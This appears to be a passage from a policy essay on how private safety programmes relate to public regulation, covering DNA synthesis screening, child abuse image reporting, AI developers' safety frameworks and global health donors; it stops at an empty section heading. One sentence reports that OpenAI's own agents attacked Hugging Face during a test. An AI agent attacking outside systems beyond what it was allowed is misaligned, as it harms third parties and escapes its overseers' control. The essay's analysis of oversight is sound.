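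Philanthropy has lowered the cost of screening DNA orders. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists several free tools, including the Common Mechanism from IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, and SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation's system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, launched IBBIS in 2024. Because these tools are free, small manufacturers can no longer use cost as their best excuse for not screening, but nothing about the tools obliges them to screen.

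The US government began to attach conditions to federal research funding in 2024. Following President Biden's executive order on AI, the White House science office issued a framework that required federally funded biologists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that said they screened orders. The framework relied mainly on the suppliers' own statements. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, which arrived 15 months after his deadline. The old framework weakened in the meantime. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, noted in October that a stricter standard was about to take effect without the promised guidance on how companies could meet it.

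### What became binding in November 2026

The White House published the *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (NSTM-6) on 5 November 2026. (Nucleic acids are DNA and the related molecule RNA.) The policy binds anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient. They may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from "Adherent Suppliers". Suppliers have to follow the policy only if they want to sell to these buyers.

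CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the screening standards and verifies the organisations that screen. The federal health department publishes the list of approved suppliers in coordination with the agriculture department. NIST will also send suppliers test orders to check whether dangerous sequences get through, rather than relying on the suppliers' own statements.

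When a university biologist with a federal grant orders a gene, she must choose a supplier from the public list. The supplier checks her identity and passes the sequence to a screener that NIST has verified. If the screener flags the order, it reports this to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier makes its own enquiries, reports any concern it can't resolve, and keeps the records for at least eight years. A privately funded start-up could buy the same gene from a company that does none of this.

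The penalties fall mainly on the buyer. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. This is a clever way to enforce a rule without a new statute, because universities fear losing their grants and will police their own purchasing, but it doesn't affect buyers who don't seek federal grants.

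Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. He also doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly, and the policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funds. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, a co-founder of SecureDNA, thought some of the wording was too loose. The rules take full effect only in October 2027, and a later president could revise them.

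NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier and customer, and bills in both chambers would partly do this. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes the Senate version, under which the commerce secretary would require gene-synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers. NTI has an interest in screening because it launched a body that offers a screening tool, but it is frank about the policy's weaknesses.

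Many of the companies agree with NTI. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking for mandatory screening, presented in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The letter was easy for the AI executives to sign because other companies would do the screening. The manufacturers' support is more impressive, though they stand to gain if the law stops rivals from undercutting them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the dangers. For example, a rule that suited large manufacturers' existing systems could shut out a newcomer with a better one.

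Even a complete American law would leave gaps. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that about 34% of the world's DNA providers are in China, and proposes putting screening on the agenda of talks between the two governments. Hopkins is somewhat more hopeful that foreign suppliers will adopt American standards to keep American customers.

### Reporting child sexual abuse images

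Private bodies that deal with child sexual abuse images have much older ties to the state. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is an American nonprofit, founded in 1984, that depends heavily on federal grants and also takes corporate and private donations. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires an internet company that learns of such an image on its service to report it to NCMEC. NCMEC staff add what they can about where the suspect or the child might be and pass the report to the police.

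A company that knowingly fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that, with lower limits for smaller companies. But the law does not require companies to look for the images, so a low number of reports may mean that a service has few of them or that the company has not checked.

The courts have also limited what NCMEC itself may do. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), NCMEC had opened an email without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that the constitutional limits on searches applied, because Congress had given NCMEC so many special duties and powers that it counted as a governmental entity, or at least as the government's agent. A defendant could therefore challenge NCMEC's conduct much as he could challenge a police officer's, even though NCMEC remained a private nonprofit.

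Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has a looser legal footing, since no statute created it. Internet providers set it up in 1996 after the police threatened to prosecute them over illegal images in online newsgroups, and the industry still pays for most of its work. IWF analysts assess reports from the public and search for illegal images themselves. They ask hosts to remove the images and give companies a list of web addresses to block. The analysts can handle illegal material because criminal law allows a defence for people who do so to prevent or detect crime. Prosecutors and police have set out in a memorandum how they will apply that defence.

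In December 2008 the IWF blocked a Wikipedia page because of the picture on an old album cover, and accidentally stopped many British users from editing the encyclopaedia. It reversed the decision after four days of bad publicity, though no court had ordered it to. The IWF later appointed a retired judge to hear final appeals, which was a sensible reform, but the IWF still chose the judge itself.

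Making a child sexual abuse image is a crime in Britain even when the purpose is to check an AI model's safeguards, so developers and charities largely had to wait for such images to appear online. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models under set conditions. These testers would need a minister's permission as well as the developer's, whereas METR needs only the developer's permission to test a model for deception.

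The state has removed the legal risk for developers willing to have their models tested, but the amendment does not require testing. The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the amendment but said that testing should not be optional. The lack of a requirement is unfortunate because unwilling developers' models most need testing.

### Who answers to whom

The table applies the five accountability questions to each programme. The first column describes Anthropic's scheme because OpenAI has said less about how Daybreak will work.

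| | Glasswing and its successor | US DNA screening under the 2026 policy | NCMEC and the IWF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand information? | Anthropic, from members | NIST and federal funders, from those who want approval or grants | NCMEC receives reports that companies must make by law; the IWF relies on tips and its own searches |
| Who sees the full findings? | Members; Anthropic sees what they share or let it retain | Screeners and suppliers; federal authorities see flagged orders | The two bodies and the police |
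| Who sets the standard? | Anthropic, with US officials for the top tier | NIST | Parliament and Congress, through the criminal law |
| Who can impose a consequence? | Anthropic, by restricting access | Federal agencies, mainly by stopping funds | Prosecutors and courts |
| How can the public remove or overrule those who decide? | No means announced | Electing a new president or persuading Congress to legislate | Changing the law; challenging NCMEC in court; appealing within the IWF |

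Private funding doesn't by itself determine how closely a programme is tied to the state. The internet industry pays for the IWF much as Anthropic pays for Glasswing, but the IWF works under a criminal law that Parliament wrote and can amend, while Anthropic writes most of its own rules. Britain is now combining public and private money on a larger scale. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. If the companies pay in full, they will supply two-thirds of the money for a laboratory whose tasks include making sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The terms deserve as much attention as the amounts, because they will determine whether the lab can publish findings that embarrass the companies.

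### What a narrow focus gains and loses

A programme against a single hazard can set clearer goals than most general AI policies have. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund, wants more than 80% of DNA companies and makers of benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants 90% of providers to spot dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that DNA should stay cheap and easy to buy for honest customers, which rules out meeting the targets by obstructing research.

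However, Sentinel also wants policies and disclosures to leave criminals unsure which suppliers are lax, a goal that is hard to reconcile with public oversight. Keeping criminals unsure is a good reason to withhold some test results from the public, but not from a regulator.

Clear measures can also make a programme look more effective than it is. A flaw that a Glasswing partner finds remains a risk until somebody repairs it, and Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws are now the slow steps. NCMEC said it received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, mostly from Amazon, which had found images in data for training AI. Amazon did not say where the images came from, so police could do little with the reports.

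Narrow programmes can also start quickly. Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 serious flaws in less than two months. American DNA companies had a common protocol in 2009, while the government took until 2026 to back screening with verification and real penalties. But Anthropic was fast partly because it consulted so few people, and its speed was part of the reason the European banks had to wait.

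The worst gaps are between programmes. Glasswing and Daybreak control which outsiders may use a hacking model, but OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and even perfect vetting of outsiders would not have stopped them. Biology has a similar gap. An AI developer might ban a user who keeps asking suspicious questions about viruses, and the same person might later order from a DNA company. The new American policy does not require the developer to warn anyone, so the company could treat that person as an ordinary customer.

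Elsewhere, the same event can produce more than one report. Under the new policy, a screener reports a flagged order, and the supplier may report it again if it still has doubts after making enquiries. Two reports may be better than none, provided that somebody matches them up. For abuse images, Britain's Online Safety Act addresses this duplication by excusing foreign companies from reporting to the National Crime Agency what they already report abroad.

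Nobody in these programmes has the job of comparing one danger with another. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whom 王 also quotes, supports DNA screening but calls it one measure among many, and would put more into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks. Critics of single-disease health campaigns often make the same complaint. NIST, unusually, tests both AI models and DNA screeners, so its staff may notice a danger that neither set of tests covers. But NIST can't move Anthropic's $100 million in credits from cyber defence to biology, or Sentinel's grants from biology to anything else. Congress can weigh vaccines against cyber defence when it votes on public spending, but private programmes set their own priorities.

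## Do private programmes displace public regulation or prepare the way for it?

The DNA companies' common protocol came 17 years before the federal policy that put real penalties behind screening. The protocol may have given officials something to build on, without which there would have been no policy. Or it may have made the problem seem already dealt with and delayed the policy by years. The dates are consistent with both explanations. The same difficulty arises with AI, where several developers published safety frameworks before legislators made such frameworks compulsory.

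### Two hypotheses that could fail

According to the displacement hypothesis, a voluntary programme lowers demand for a law, draws experts away from government and lets companies define what counts as safe. The first effect is known as pre-emption by self-regulation, in which a law fails or passes in a weaker form because a voluntary programme has made it seem less necessary. (American lawyers also use "pre-emption" for the overriding of state law by federal law.) According to the preparation hypothesis, the programme trains staff and develops methods and norms that a law later makes binding.

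Stated this loosely, both hypotheses fit almost any event. Believers in preparation can say that it is too early if no law follows, while believers in displacement can say of any law that does follow that it would otherwise have been stricter. The predictions in this table are specific enough to be proved wrong.

| | Displacement predicts | Preparation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for law | Support for a bill falls after companies act, and similar bills fail more often where programmes are strong | Support holds up, and laws arrive sooner where programmes are strong |
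| Experts | People trained in the programmes stay with companies and nonprofits | Many of them go on to work for regulators |
| Standards | Companies can still change the standard after a law refers to it | The regulator can tighten the standard against the companies' wishes |

A programme might also have no effect on the law. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers agreements in which a government offers companies publicity and modest technical help for reaching environmental goals. Such agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already made a tax infeasible. An observer who sees a voluntary programme and no tax might then wrongly conclude that the programme prevented the tax.

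### A model of pre-emption

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that citizens who want a law must spend time and money learning about the problem, organising and lobbying. Companies know this and decide in advance how far to restrain themselves. Citizens then consider whether a campaign is still worth the trouble.

The model borrows from the economics of market entry. An established company can sometimes keep a rival out by making entry unprofitable, for example by building enough spare capacity to threaten a price war. In this model, the public takes the place of the rival, and campaigning for a law takes the place of entering the market. Companies deter a campaign by treating the public better than they otherwise would, so that a law would add too little to justify the campaign's cost.

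Suppose a law would remove 100 units of harm, but citizens would have to spend 30 units on lobbying to get it enacted, for a net gain of 70. If companies voluntarily remove 71 units, citizens do better by not lobbying. Society is then slightly better off than under the law, nobody spends anything on lobbying, and the companies avoid having to remove the other 29 units.

If there is a 30% chance that the companies abandon the programme and nothing replaces it, its expected value is 0.7 × 71, or 49.7, about 20 less than the value of the law. To be worth 70 at that level of risk, the programme would have to remove all 100 units, as the law does. The original programme is worth only one unit more than the law, so a risk of abandonment above about 1.4% would make it worth less.

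These results depend heavily on the assumptions, as some variations on the example show.

| Assumption | Net value of the law | Expected value of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Companies always keep their promise | 70 | 71 |
| 30% chance of abandonment, with no replacement | 70 | 49.7 |
| 30% chance of abandonment, after which citizens get the law at the usual cost | 70 | 70.7 |
| 30% chance of abandonment with no replacement, and poor enforcement lets the law remove only 70 units | 40 | 49.7 |
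| Companies keep their promise, and their work cuts the cost of enacting the law to 10 | 90 | 71 |

Broken promises harm citizens less than the difficulty of getting a law afterwards. If citizens can campaign again as easily as before, their only significant loss is the harm they suffer while waiting. The damage also depends on citizens misjudging the risk. If they had known that the programme was worth only 49.7, they would have campaigned for the law. Reliable information about whether companies keep their promises therefore protects citizens even when the promises are voluntary.

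The cost of legislating matters too. If the law cost 60 units to enact, companies could stop it by removing only 41, so they can promise less where legislation is difficult. But a programme may also make legislation easier by supplying a test that legislators can copy. In the last row of the table, which shows this effect, the law is worth 90 and the voluntary programme no longer stops it. The companies have then prepared the way for a law they may not have wanted.

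*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) studies self-regulation and public regulation over time, and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. A few years' delay may be tolerable when a harm stays about the same from year to year, but it is more worrying for AI, because models can become much more dangerous while legislators wait to see how a voluntary programme turns out.

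Maxwell and his co-authors also looked for evidence in companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that this growth led companies to cut their releases. The finding supports the claim that companies respond to the threat of a law, but it doesn't show whether their response then prevented one.

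### Does voluntary action reduce support for a law?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, studied this question by surveying American voters, environmental activists and government officials. They first asked people whether they supported a strict measure, such as a ban on selling bluefin tuna. They then asked people to imagine that companies had acted voluntarily, and asked about the measure again. In one version, all tuna companies agreed not to fish in 20% of the waters where bluefin live. In others, the share was 40%, or only half of the companies agreed. The surveys used the same method for fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides, plastic packaging and wind turbines that kill birds.

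*Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018) describes surveys of 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group; 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition; 1,708 members of the public; and two groups of officials, with 923 and 608 people.

Audubon supporters' backing for the strict measure fell by about 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100 when every company took a demanding step, and by about 15 when every company took an easy one. Support among officials in the first group fell less, by about 12 and 9 points respectively. When only half the companies joined, support usually fell by no more than a few points in either group, however much those companies promised.

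With the second group of officials, the researchers varied how many companies took part. Officials' support for the law fell by 6 percentage points when 95% of companies joined and by 11 when all of them did. A few companies' refusal to join may therefore help considerably to sustain support for a law.

In the fuel efficiency example, the strict law would have required every new car to reach 60 miles per gallon. The easy voluntary step was 40, which Malhotra and colleagues chose because it was close to the existing standard. Malhotra (2019) later described simulations based on the results, in which supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, but in only 16% when the whole industry made a shallow commitment and 4% when it made a deep one. He concluded that industry-wide greenwashing may work, and that outside bodies may need to audit companies and tell the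 public what they are really doing.

This is good evidence that voluntary action can weaken support for a law, but people were reacting to imaginary programmes in which the companies kept their word. Only 16% of the petition signers the researchers emailed completed the survey, as did 9% and 6% of the officials they invited. Most of those officials worked in local government and would never vote on a national ban. The experiments also measured opinions, not whether any bill passed.

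A company's announcement can have the opposite effect if it draws attention to a problem. Other experiments have found that corporate action can increase support for legislation, depending on people's politics. The type of law may partly explain the difference. In those experiments, the law would have required what companies were already doing, whereas the strict measures in the environmental surveys went much further. Voluntary action might therefore increase support for a law that copies it but reduce support for one that goes beyond it. Both hypotheses would then be partly true, and the same distinction may matter for the AI laws.

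### Do companies keep their voluntary promises?

The American chemical industry created a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after a few accidents had damaged every company's reputation. The accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, did the most damage. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The whole industry suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem at length.

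*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme with many rules and very little enforcement. The chemical industry's trade association required its roughly 180 members to adopt Responsible Care, which included more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company could satisfy the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check. The association had never expelled a member for doing badly.

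Some scholars thought that members of such a programme would improve anyway, because executives would be embarrassed in front of their peers, adopt new norms and learn from one another. Others expected careless companies to join to hide among careful ones, and members to adopt the rules only on paper. King and Lenox compared members with non-members, and their findings supported the second view. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

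Lenox told the *Duke Chronicle*, a student newspaper, that the research covered 1,500 chemical companies and allowed for differences in plant size and products (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Georgia-Pacific, a participant, still thought the programme effective. Later research on individual plants gives that view little support, and on some measures the participants' pollution worsened relative to that of other plants.

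*Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when a promise to self-regulate leads to real improvement. It uses data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities that were already regulated under the Clean Air Act. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on an organisation's existing sense of obligation but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations. Related research finds that companies are more willing to report their own violations when they fear discovery, for example after a recent inspection or prosecution.

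Voluntary programmes thus seem to work best for the companies that need them least. That is a serious weakness if a programme replaces a law, since the law would also have covered the other companies. But neither study tested whether voluntary programmes displace regulation. The chemical companies remained subject to environmental law throughout, and nobody compared them with an industry that faced the same threat of regulation but had no voluntary programme.

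It is also uncertain how far findings about pollution apply to AI. Regulators can measure chimney emissions more easily than a model's tendency to deceive, so a careless AI developer may be able to hide more easily than a careless polluter. But there are only a few leading developers, and journalists, rivals and former employees watch them closely. King and Lenox's worry about a "smoke screen", in which a shared programme makes good and bad companies look alike, still seems relevant, because several developers now have a safety framework and few outsiders could say whose is the strictest.

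### How safety frameworks reached the law

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies promised governments they would publish their own frameworks.

The early versions of AI companies' risk management practices were vague, and their defenders thought this was reasonable. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky (2024) compared them to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases, learns from and improves. He thought detailed regulation would be premature because the risks were so poorly understood, but that mature risk management could take decades to develop. He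 wanted policymakers to encourage companies to develop their practices quickly and keep revising them.

This is the most practical form of the preparation hypothesis, and part of it has come true. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to producing a framework as a way of meeting their obligations under the AI Act. Companies had been trying out the idea for two years, so legislators and officials did not have to invent it.

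The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, so these cases show that a private practice can become a public duty, but not that the law depended on the practice. In 2024, when the frameworks were still new, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Without the frameworks, California might have ended up with a stricter law, or with none.

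The veto is also consistent with displacement, since a strict bill failed and a milder one based on the companies' own practice became law. But Newsom's main stated objection was that SB 1047 focused on the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them. He may have had other reasons, but nothing he said indicates that he rejected the bill because companies were already regulating themselves.

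Private programmes have so far done less to prepare the way for public standards. SB 53 requires developers to have thresholds for dangerous abilities but lets them choose the thresholds. Rost went further in 2026, calling voluntary commitments the operative governance mechanism for the most capable AI systems. This may understate the importance of the EU's powers, which became enforceable that August. One would expect a period in which developers are governed mainly by private rules whether those rules are displacing public regulation or are halfway through preparing the way for it.

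### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it said that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

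Anthropic weakened its policy, but the new version also added regular risk reports. These give outsiders more to read than before, and METR has criticised one of them in public. However, the pledge was the part of the policy that set out what Anthropic would have to give up if things went badly.

This case shows that a developer can withdraw an important safety promise on its own. SB 53 was already in force but did not prevent the withdrawal, because a developer required to follow its own framework can still rewrite it. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that the law had made the companies' norms binding. The law did require them to have a framework, which is useful but a much weaker constraint.

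The case fits the example in which companies abandon a programme that had stopped a law, but the dropped pledge is not itself evidence that this happened. To show that it did, one would need to find legislators who opposed or weakened a bill because they trusted Anthropic to pause. Some may have done so.

The pledge may also have been too much to expect of one company. A developer that pauses alone makes the whole sacrifice while its rivals catch up, and the world may be no safer. This is the free-rider problem that chemical companies faced, and a law covering all developers would largely remove it. To the extent that Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge is convincing, it weakens the case for relying on such pledges instead of regulation.

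### Self-policing in Washington

The US government's approach looks most like displacement. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported on the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026. In the same week, the president vowed never to "stifle" AI. He was offering the public the companies' own controls while declining to regulate the companies.

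The survey experiments suggest that a voluntary accord might reduce public demand for a law. Most of the leading American developers signed the accord, and respondents cared more about how many companies took part than about how much the companies promised. A modest agreement that nearly every company signs may therefore reduce that demand more than a strict policy at one company does. Researchers could test this cheaply by asking people whether they support a licensing law before and after describing the accord to them.

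However, Lyon's explanation fits at least as well. Hatheway notes that the administration spent its first year dismantling the previous government's AI safety frameworks and issued an executive order in December 2025 to combat state AI regulation. It opposed regulation long before the companies signed anything. The accord may have given the president a better argument for a decision he had already made. The accord would count as displacement only if it also changed the minds of people who would otherwise have supported a law, and nobody has yet shown that it did.

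Hatheway's figures on experts have a similar problem. She reports that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector, attracted by pay that universities cannot match, and that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands. These conditions certainly make it harder for a regulator to recruit. But most of those graduates probably left to build products, and would have done so even if no company had a safety programme. The figures therefore don't show that safety programmes make recruitment harder for regulators.

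The careers of people who work in the programmes would be better evidence. But even a full record of those careers would not show whether some people would have worked for a regulator if a nonprofit evaluator had not offered better pay, because it would not include the jobs they never applied for.

### Developers that ask for binding rules

Several AI developers have asked for regulation, which seems odd if companies adopt voluntary programmes to avoid it. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 a year earlier, before it became law. Not all developers agree. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged the US government to lower barriers for open models, whose weights anyone can download.

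Companies can have good reasons to want a law. One that takes expensive precautions would like its rivals to take them too, and its executives may also be sincerely frightened of what they are building. But Innes and Sam (2008), in their study of pollution, mention that companies may also act voluntarily for a less admirable reason, to encourage the government to set stricter standards that raise rivals' costs. A developer that already employs safety staff and works with evaluators would pay relatively little to comply with a law requiring both, while a new competitor would start from nothing. OpenAI may also prefer one national law to different rules in each state.

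Outsiders can't infer these motives from a general call for regulation, because it commits a company to almost nothing. Sam Altman asked Congress in 2023 to create an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

Positions on particular bills are better evidence, because a company has to accept or reject specific obligations. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic asked for substantial changes to it and eventually said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic was more enthusiastic about SB 53, a less strict Californian bill that mostly required what the company was already doing.

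Two bills are a small sample, but they are consistent with the possibility that the survey experiments raised. Voluntary programmes seem to make it easier to pass a law that copies them, and developers are more comfortable with such a law than with one that goes further. Legislators who want a stricter law can expect less support from the industry, and perhaps from the public as well if nearly every company has already made some voluntary commitment.

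## What happened when health, nuclear and aviation safety programmes ran beside the state?

AI safety programmes are too young to show the long-term effects of others doing part of a public authority's job, but health, nuclear power and aviation have decades of experience with this. Donors built single-disease programmes that ran alongside health ministries, nuclear utilities set up their own inspectorate, and Boeing employees certified parts of the company's aircraft on the government's behalf. The nuclear programme has the best claim to have left the regulator stronger, though the public still can't read its findings.

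### Single-disease programmes in health

Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries, started in 2000 with $750 million from the Gates Foundation. The Global Fund, created in 2002, pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The US government launched the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) in 2003. Governments supply most of the Global Fund's money and all of PEPFAR's, so these two are not private programmes in the way that Anthropic's are. But all three are outside bodies with their own priorities from the point of view of a health minister in a country that receives the money.

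Suppose PEPFAR pays a nonprofit to run an HIV clinic at a district hospital. The nonprofit pays nurses more than the ministry does and often hires them from the hospital's other wards. Drugs arrive through the programme's own warehouse. The clinic sends its figures to the nonprofit, which sends them to American officials, and the ministry might not get a copy. If measles breaks out, the minister can't move the nurses or the money. The clinic is accountable, through the nonprofit and American officials, to Congress and American voters, but not to its patients or their government.

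Donors often had good reasons to bypass health ministries. In 2009 Sweden and the Netherlands suspended health aid to Zambia after allegations that ministry officials had embezzled money, and the Global Fund later moved its grants from the ministry to a United Nations agency. War can also leave a ministry able to run very little. *Exploring the influence of the Global Fund and the GAVI Alliance* (Patel, Cummings and Roberts, 2015) covers 19 countries affected by armed conflict, where health systems are commonly weak and the burden of disease is high. Donors can most easily justify bypassing the ministry in such places, but doing so does not make the ministry more capable.

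The programmes saved many lives. Bendavid and colleagues (2012) compared adult deaths in 27 African countries and found that the odds of dying fell by about 16% more in PEPFAR's focus countries than in the others. The ministries probably could not have achieved this alone in the same few years.

Maximizing Positive Synergies, a 2009 review by a group led by the World Health Organization (WHO), was the best-known early attempt to weigh such gains against the harms. By then the initiatives supplied about two-thirds of outside funding for HIV and 60% for malaria. The reviewers found that the initiatives had expanded treatment quickly and given charities and patients a larger role, but had also drawn national plans towards donors' priorities and set up separate systems for supplies and reporting. The evidence was too limited for an overall verdict, so the group asked for better data, and for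 targets that covered health systems as well as diseases. *Re-thinking global health sector efforts for HIV and tuberculosis epidemic control* describes a bolder proposal from the same period, never carried out, to merge the Global Fund and Gavi into one fund for all the UN's health goals.

Donors' priorities could differ widely from local need. Rwanda's government reported in 2006 that donors had set aside $47 million for HIV, which affected about 3% of adults, and $1 million for managing childhood illnesses. The effects of HIV aid on other services were mixed. Grépin (2012) found that in sub-Saharan Africa it was associated with more blood testing of pregnant women but lower rates of some childhood vaccinations. In Rwanda, Price and colleagues (2009) found that the use of most other services rose at 30 health centres that had added basic HIV care.

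Some of the harm depends on how many staff a health centre can spare. In *Interactions between Global Health Initiatives and Country Health Systems*, Cavalli, Bamba and colleagues (2010) observed a campaign in Mali that gave whole communities drugs against five tropical diseases. They studied two rural districts with eight health centres each. A nurse handing out tablets in the villages can't see patients at the centre, and a centre with four nurses can manage without her more easily than a centre with one.

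Clear measures of success could also mislead the programmes' funders. Gavi used to pay governments $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating. Lim and colleagues (2008) compared those reports with household surveys. Governments had reported 13.9 million additional children, but the survey-based estimate was 7.4 million. Gavi had paid out $290 million, when the survey estimate would have justified about $150 million. Gavi could withhold payment, but it had no independent count to help it decide when to do so.

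### Attempts to bring the donors back under national plans

The Global Fund's answer to the problem was the country coordinating mechanism, a national committee of officials, charities, donors and people living with the diseases that applies for grants and oversees them. It gave patients a say that many ministries had never offered, but it often duplicated an existing national AIDS council. *National and subnational HIV/AIDS coordination* reviewed studies in seven countries, based on 179 national and 218 subnational interviews conducted between 2006 and 2008. The initiatives had increased political commitment and transparency and brought in people from outside the health sector. However, participation was often shallow, and some initiatives bypassed the coordinating bodies, especially in the districts.

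In the Paris Declaration of 2005, donors promised to follow recipient countries' plans and use their systems for spending and reporting. The declaration set 13 targets for 2010, but donors and recipients met only one, narrowly, on coordinating technical assistance. It imposed no penalty for missing the other 12.

Joint sector funding went further, in that donors paid into a common fund for one national health plan, the ministry spent the money, and all the donors accepted the same report. This gives a minister real control, but a donor can no longer tell its taxpayers which mosquito nets their money bought. One corrupt official can also harm all the donors at once, which is why the Zambian scandal did so much damage.

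By 2023 the same complaints had led to another agreement, the Lusaka Agenda. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, health leaders from Kenya and Norway chaired the talks, with support from the Wellcome Trust, and the result was five "key shifts". These include strengthening primary care and helping countries pay for more of their own services. Medicus Mundi's *The Lusaka Agenda* (2024) reproduces the opening, which credits the initiatives with "enormous progress" before calling on them to change. WHO (2023) supported aligning the initiatives with priorities that countries set.

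The Global Fund (2023) welcomed the agenda and said its new strategy already reflected many of the shifts. That could mean the fund was ahead of its critics, or that it did not expect to change much. In a later paper, the fund asked its own board whether and how to take specific parts forward. In February 2024, African heads of state decided to support a mechanism for holding the initiatives to the agenda, and WHO's African office based its guidance to governments on that decision (WHO AFRO, 2025). But the African Union can't dismiss the Global Fund's board or cut its budget, so the mechanism will depend mostly on the initiatives' wish to avoid embarrassment. Basic information was also slow to arrive. Mwisongo, Soumare and Nabyonga-Orem (2016), in *An analytical perspective of Global health initiatives in Tanzania and Zambia*, noted that little was known about how the initiatives operated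 within countries, more than ten years after the largest had begun.

The United States then showed how quickly a donor could leave when it froze most foreign aid in January 2025 and closed its aid agency, USAID, that July. UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, estimated that in the worst case, a permanent end to American HIV funding, there could be 4 million additional deaths by 2029. Congress preserved some of the funding by removing a $400 million cut to PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, from a package of savings, a decision that African governments could lobby for but not vote on.

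Countries suffered most where a donor had run an entire service. South Africa bought most of its own HIV drugs, so it could keep supplying them, but it lost thousands of health workers whom PEPFAR had paid. In Nigeria, three outside initiatives had financed most HIV services (Chima and Homedes, 2015, *Impact of global health governance on country health systems*), and legislators hurriedly added about $200 million to the health budget. Many governments also lost a source of data on child deaths and their causes when USAID stopped the Demographic and Health Surveys.

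Think Global Health's *The Lusaka Agenda Shows the Power of Community Voices* treats the dismantling of USAID as a reason to return money and decisions to African governments. Other reformers seem to agree. Think Global Health's *The Future of Global Health* finds that recommendations since 2025 have put more emphasis on shifting decision-making, merging the initiatives and raising domestic funds, and less on strengthening health systems. The reduced emphasis on health systems is odd, because a ministry that takes over an HIV programme will need one to run it.

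### The nuclear industry's private inspectorate

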